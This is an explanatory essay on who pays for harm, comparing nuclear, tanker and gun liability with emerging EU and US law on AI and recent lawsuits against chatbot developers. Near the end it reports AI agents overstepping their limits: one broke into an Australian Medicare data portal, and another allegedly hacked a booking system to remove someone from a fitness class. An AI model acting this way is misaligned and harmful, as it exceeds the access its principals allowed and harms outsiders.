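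No jury decided whether Boeing was liable. Even if it had lost, the claims could not have bankrupted it in the way Wentworth's critics imagined, because in November 2001 Congress limited aircraft manufacturers' liability to their insurance cover. It had set the same limit for airlines eleven days after the attacks. Congress also set up a public fund, which paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. Around 97% of bereaved families accepted the money and gave up the right to sue the airlines. Regulators made airlines fit reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003, five months before Hellerstein's ruling.

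### Why the law often charges an operator

The outcomes differ mainly in whether anybody near the danger has a licence and insurance:

| Harm | Who pays first | Who pays next | What a larger company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear accident | Operator's insurer, $500 million | All reactor owners, to about $16 billion in total | The reactor's supplier pays victims nothing |
| Indian nuclear accident | Operator, $12 million to $360 million | The state, to about $400 million in total | The supplier pays only under a contract |
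| Tanker spill under the conventions | Shipowner, up to about $120 million | Oil receivers, to about $280 million or $1 billion in total | The charterer pays only if it was reckless |
| American shooting | Shooter, without limit | Usually nobody | The gun manufacturer pays only under an exception |
| Fertilizer bomb | Bomber, without limit | Usually nobody | The manufacturer won in court |
| 9/11 attacks | Public fund, about $7 billion | Airlines and others, up to their insurance | Boeing's liability stopped at its insurance |

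For reactors and tankers, lawmakers put liability on a party with direct control over the danger and required it to carry insurance. They have rarely looked for the richest firm. The required insurance solves much of the judgment-proof problem without making the manufacturer liable, and it can work even if the operator is fairly small. Many tankers, for example, belong to companies that own only one ship, but the insurer can still pay.

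The system depends on authorities being able to stop anyone who isn't insured. The United States has fewer than 100 operating reactors, and the regulator knows where each one is. A port can turn away a tanker without a certificate. Nobody can check that tens of millions of gun owners are insured, or that everyone who might buy a few bags of fertilizer is. A law requiring them to carry insurance would miss thieves and customers who give false names, and insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate harm.

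Car insurance, which covers well over 200 million American drivers, is the obvious counterexample. It works moderately well because cars have number plates and drivers who hit somebody usually didn't mean to. Even so, about one American driver in seven has no insurance, and the minimum cover in many states is only $25,000 or $30,000 per injured person. These gaps may be tolerable when a typical crash injures one or two people, but they would not be if one uninsured driver in a million could do as much damage as a reactor accident.

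## Who pays for harm done with AI

Most AI users have no licence that could be revoked and no insurance against the harm they might do, so lawmakers can't simply copy the liability rules for nuclear reactors and oil tankers. The European Union has decided to treat AI developers as manufacturers. In the United States, judges are applying ordinary tort law to chatbots case by case, while legislators disagree about whether developers should face more or less liability.

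### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces, although a big enough update can make an old product count as new. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

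The liability is strict, but victims have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Anyone the product injures can claim, whether or not they used it. The American court that ruled on the Oklahoma City bomb asked what buyers of ammonium nitrate expected, but asking about the public makes much more sense when a product harms third parties.

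Manufacturers have to allow for some misuse, such as mistakes by children or distracted workers. If a criminal exploits a defect, as a hacker does with a security flaw, the manufacturer must still compensate the victim in full, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the criminal. Wentworth proposed a similar rule for guns. But if the product had no defect, the manufacturer owes nothing, even if the criminal can't pay. When a model helps someone plan an attack, its manufacturer's liability will therefore depend largely on whether courts consider that help a defect.

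A developer can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the harmful behaviour, since a manufacturer remains responsible for a product that can learn to do unexpected things. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available. This test covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which can be years for a developer that hosts its model. If outside researchers published a flaw during that period, the developer could no longer rely on what people knew at launch. Countries may also drop this defence, and Finland plans to continue without it.

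### Several companies, one injury

Suppose a startup builds a tool for reading medical scans on top of a large developer's model, and a defect in the model costs a patient €2 million. The patient can claim the full amount from the startup, which made the tool, or from the developer, which made the defective component. If the startup has only €100,000, the developer will pay at least €1.9 million.

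This is close to residual producer liability, except that the patient can claim directly from the developer, which then has to pursue the startup for its €100,000. The developer is not liable if it proves that the startup's design or instructions caused the defect.

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it to work, becomes a manufacturer too. For example, a company that retrained a customer service model to give medical advice, and then put it to work, would be liable for bad advice unless it could prove that the damage came from a part of the model it hadn't affected. That could be very hard to prove, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

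The hospital that uses the unmodified tool isn't on the list of liable parties. Victims can still sue it under national law, but they usually have to prove it was at fault. The same goes for an individual who uses AI to hurt someone.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If a university researcher posts a model online and a company builds it into a product and sells it, the company is liable for the model's defects and the researcher is not. The company therefore has a reason to test the model before using it.

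The outcome is less clear when a large company gives away an open-weight model. A product can count as commercial even if it is free, and some open-weight licences restrict what people may do with the model, so it may not qualify as open-source. If the developer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer or the developer's authorised representative, which helps when a foreign developer is hard to reach. But a model that somebody downloads directly may have neither an importer nor a representative.

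### What European victims can claim

In the European Union, only people can make these claims, so if an AI agent wrecks a company's computers, the company has to use other laws. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for lost data that they don't use for work, and for damage to property unless they use it only for work.

This Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. A family may have a claim under it if an AI agent permanently deletes their photographs, but not if the agent makes a disastrous investment for them or publishes their medical records.

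AI cases could be too expensive for victims to prove, so courts can order companies to hand over relevant evidence, and victims don't have to explain how the model works. If the technology still makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a victim only has to show that a defect probably existed or probably caused the damage. The court then presumes that it did unless the company proves otherwise.

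Many countries have been slow to adopt the rules. By about August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing them into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. A directive is addressed to governments, so until a country passes its own law, a victim there generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company.

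### The law that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue anyone whose carelessness with AI caused harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The dropped law would have applied to deployers and other professional users as well as developers. It would have covered any loss that national law compensates, including loss from discrimination, and companies could have claimed under it too. If a court found that a defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, it would often have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. For example, if a hospital had ignored the instructions for its scanning tool, an injured patient might not have had to prove that following them would have changed the tool's output.

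So Europe mainly lost a way to hold users liable. Victims can still sue users, but must prove the causal link under national rules that differ across the 27 member states. The loss is probably modest, because the proposal would not have made anyone pay who wasn't at fault.

Earlier, in 2020, the European Parliament asked for a bigger change. It wanted strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for death or injury, which is close to the nuclear model. The Commission didn't include this scheme in its proposal.

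### Character.AI and Google

The most important American ruling so far came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He spent months talking to chatbots that imitated fictional characters on an app called Character.AI before he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its two founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true, so the ruling did not decide what happened.

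The companies argued that the app wasn't a product, and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Earlier courts had often accepted arguments like the one that the app wasn't a product. For example, when a woman claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, a court ruled that the ideas in a game aren't a product.

The judge in Garcia's case let her use product liability law to sue over the app's design, specifically the lack of age checks and the decision to make chatbots imitate human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the chatbots expressed. On free speech, the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output counts as speech.

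This reasoning could help strangers as well as users. Florida extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. In 2022 a Florida court applied product liability law to the Lyft app after a driver hit a man who said the app had distracted the driver. Extending that ruling to a chatbot whose design makes a user dangerous would be a small step, although a user who attacks somebody, unlike a distracted driver, has chosen to do harm.

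The claims against Google matter more for deciding which defendant should pay. Google was by far the richest company involved. Character Technologies raised $193 million from investors in 2023, and Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character's technology and rehire its founders.

The judge didn't treat Google's wealth as a reason to make it pay. Garcia had to connect it to the app, and she did so in two ways:

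- *Google supplied a component.* She alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model while they worked at Google, and that Google had helped to integrate its technology into the app. If Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public, this claim would have failed.
- *Google knowingly helped.* Its employees had warned about the dangers of an earlier chatbot, and it later supplied computing power that Character Technologies couldn't do without. Routine business services wouldn't have been enough, but Google had adapted its services to this customer.

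A cloud provider that rents out standard computers without asking how they will be used seems fairly safe from liability, while one that works closely with a developer may have to share the developer's liability. Standard Oil faced a similar risk because of its safety manuals. Tying liability to involvement makes sense as a way to find companies that could have prevented the harm, but it also gives cloud providers a reason to avoid working closely with developers.

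In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson denied that the company had created, designed or managed Character.AI's app "or any component part of it".

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided the case, and the court dismissed it, leaving 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the lawsuit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The ruling may persuade other judges, but it doesn't bind them.

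### When a chatbot user hurts somebody else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, claiming that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

Under end-user liability, Adams's estate could claim only from her son's estate. But his estate is also suing OpenAI, over his death. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause that case because of the similar one in state court. In April 2026 the judge refused, partly because the state case focuses on the murder and the federal case on the suicide, according to the Daily Journal (2026). The ruling was procedural. Courthouse News reported that both estates are claiming negligence and strict liability for a defective design and a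 failure to warn.

If Adams's estate wins, how much OpenAI pays could depend heavily on California's rules for dividing damages. A defendant there can generally be made to pay all of a victim's financial losses, but only its own share of damages for things like lost companionship. Suppose a jury awards $1 million for financial losses and $9 million for the rest, and finds the son 80% responsible and OpenAI 20%. If the son's estate had no money, OpenAI would pay the full $1 million plus 20% of the $9 million, which comes to $2.8 million, or 28% of the total. Under the EU's rules, a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to the harm would owe all the damages.

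Other suits concern mass shootings. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After 30 new plaintiffs joined the victims' legal action, there were 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

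In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

A widow in Florida claims that ChatGPT helped a man plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which concerns a North Carolina woman who allegedly got a "personalized plan" from ChatGPT for murdering her husband.

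If the allegation about OpenAI's staff is true, the first part of the company's Florida defence would be much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI would then be like a bar that keeps serving an obviously drunk customer, the case where the evidence for seller liability is strongest. But a court should be careful about making liability depend on what a company's staff actually noticed, because if OpenAI owed nothing for threats that nobody had seen, it could save money by employing fewer people to look. The court can avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable company would have noticed.

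None of these cases seems to have produced a ruling yet on whether a developer must pay for a user's violence. Law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to avoid strict liability for AI companies if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released or monitored its model. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that deployers and hosting companies should pay a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

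### State governments sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explained that they coordinated the eight suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

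The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. They list violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions among the harms. Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

These suits largely avoid the question of whether the user or the developer caused an injury, because they are about OpenAI's own statements and conduct. That should make them easier to win than a claim over a particular death, but it also limits how much they can do about third-party harm. A developer that openly warned people its model could help murderers would have an answer to the main accusation, but the warning wouldn't protect the victims.

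### Bills for and against developers

American legislators have proposed almost every position on liability:

| Measure | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, US Congress | The developer of a defective system, and a deployer that substantially changes or deliberately misuses it | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |
| RISE Act, US Congress | The professional who used the AI, if the developer had disclosed enough about it | Introduced in June 2025, not enacted |
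| Rhode Island S 358 | The developer, if no user or modifier intended or could have foreseen the harm | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | The user but not the developer, for the largest disasters | The governor signed a different bill, SB 315 |
| New York S 5668 | The business that runs a chatbot, but not the developer that licensed it | Introduced in 2025 |
| California AB 316 | Left to the courts, but nobody can blame the AI's autonomy | In force since January 2026 |

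The two bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. According to Axios, the main AI-specific law Congress has enacted so far bans publishing intimate images without consent.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act about two weeks after Megan Garcia and other parents testified to a Senate committee. The senators argue that companies will design safer systems if victims can sue them. The Act would make AI systems products under federal law, settling nationwide a question that the judge in Garcia's case answered only for her claims. It would also stop developers from using contracts to escape liability, whereas Ball would rely on contracts to divide it.

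Like the EU's rules, the AI LEAD Act holds developers of any size liable for defects. Neither bases liability on which company in the chain is richest, as the largest-producer rule would.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, takes nearly the opposite view in the RISE Act. If a doctor, lawyer or other professional used AI to serve a client and the AI made an error, the developer would be immune from lawsuits. In return, the developer would have to publish details of how it trained and tested the model and what instructions governed the model's behaviour. It would lose this immunity if it had been reckless. Lummis argues that professionals already have a duty to use their own judgment, and that developers need predictable rules to keep innovating.

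This is about the most favourable setting for end-user liability. Professionals can check the output, they often have malpractice insurance, and disclosure would help them choose the more accurate product. De Chiara and colleagues' model supports making the professional liable under those conditions, but not once the AI is so reliable that careful doctors stop checking it.

Rhode Island's bill, from state senator Victoria Gu, follows Weil's proposal for harm that the user neither intended nor could have foreseen. If an AI system injured someone other than the user by doing something on its own that would be negligent or criminal if a person did it, the developer would have to pay the victim, even if the developer had taken reasonable care. Weil justifies this by arguing that only the developer could have prevented the harm and that the victim might get nothing under negligence law.

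The Rhode Island bill uses Calabresi's test rather than Erdil's. If a terrorist with no money used a model to plan an attack, the bill's strict liability wouldn't apply, because the user meant to do harm. The victims would have to prove that the developer was negligent. These are the cases in which Erdil wants the largest producer to pay.

New York's bill would make the deployer liable when a chatbot gives someone false or harmful information. In the best-known case of this kind, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer the wrong rules for a bereavement fare, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay the customer about C$800. Holding the deployer liable seems sensible for a loss like that, because an airline knows its own refund policy, can test the chatbot against it, and can easily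 afford the damages.

California's AB 316 addresses Air Canada's argument. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by claiming that the system acted autonomously. It can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was to blame, so the law doesn't decide which company should pay.

### When the developer is also the user

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's own AI agents broke into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age.

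OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it would be the defendant under either producer or end-user liability. It could choose how the agent was trained, what task it had and which systems it could reach, and it could pay for the damage, so the case for making it liable is about as strong as possible.

Liability is much harder to assign when a customer runs the agent. Axios describes another Australian incident, in which a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The man hadn't asked for anything illegal and may not have foreseen this. He would pay under end-user liability, but the developer probably would under the Rhode Island bill.

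Even if the victims of a breach like the Medicare one knew whom to sue, they might not get any money. The Directive could apply to an agent like OpenAI's, because the European Union counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. But the Directive doesn't provide compensation for leaked data, and governments can't claim under it. European victims would have to rely on privacy law or prove negligence.

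The three months of silence may be a bigger problem, because victims can't sue over a breach they don't know about. If a developer sells its agent to another company, either one might notice the breach and have a reason to blame the other, but a company that runs its own agent can reduce what it owes by saying nothing. A duty to report serious incidents quickly would therefore help more here than changing who is liable.

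### Small harms and disasters

Of the measures in the table, only Illinois's SB 3444 would set different liability rules for catastrophes and minor accidents, and it would protect developers in the worst cases. The new Directive and California's AB 316 don't distinguish between the two. California's SB 53 singles out catastrophic risks, but it requires precautions and gives victims no new right to compensation.

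Europe has moved away from treating small and large harms differently. The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage and let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive drops the €500 exclusion and bans caps, but the old rules still apply to older products. For newer products, a developer faces the same liability rule whether its model ruins one laptop or kills ten thousand people, although its assets limit what it can pay.

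The exception is nuclear accidents, which the Directive leaves to the international conventions and their compulsory insurance. The Directive doesn't require insurance for AI. If the liable companies go bankrupt, a country may choose to set up a fund to compensate their victims, preferably without using public money.
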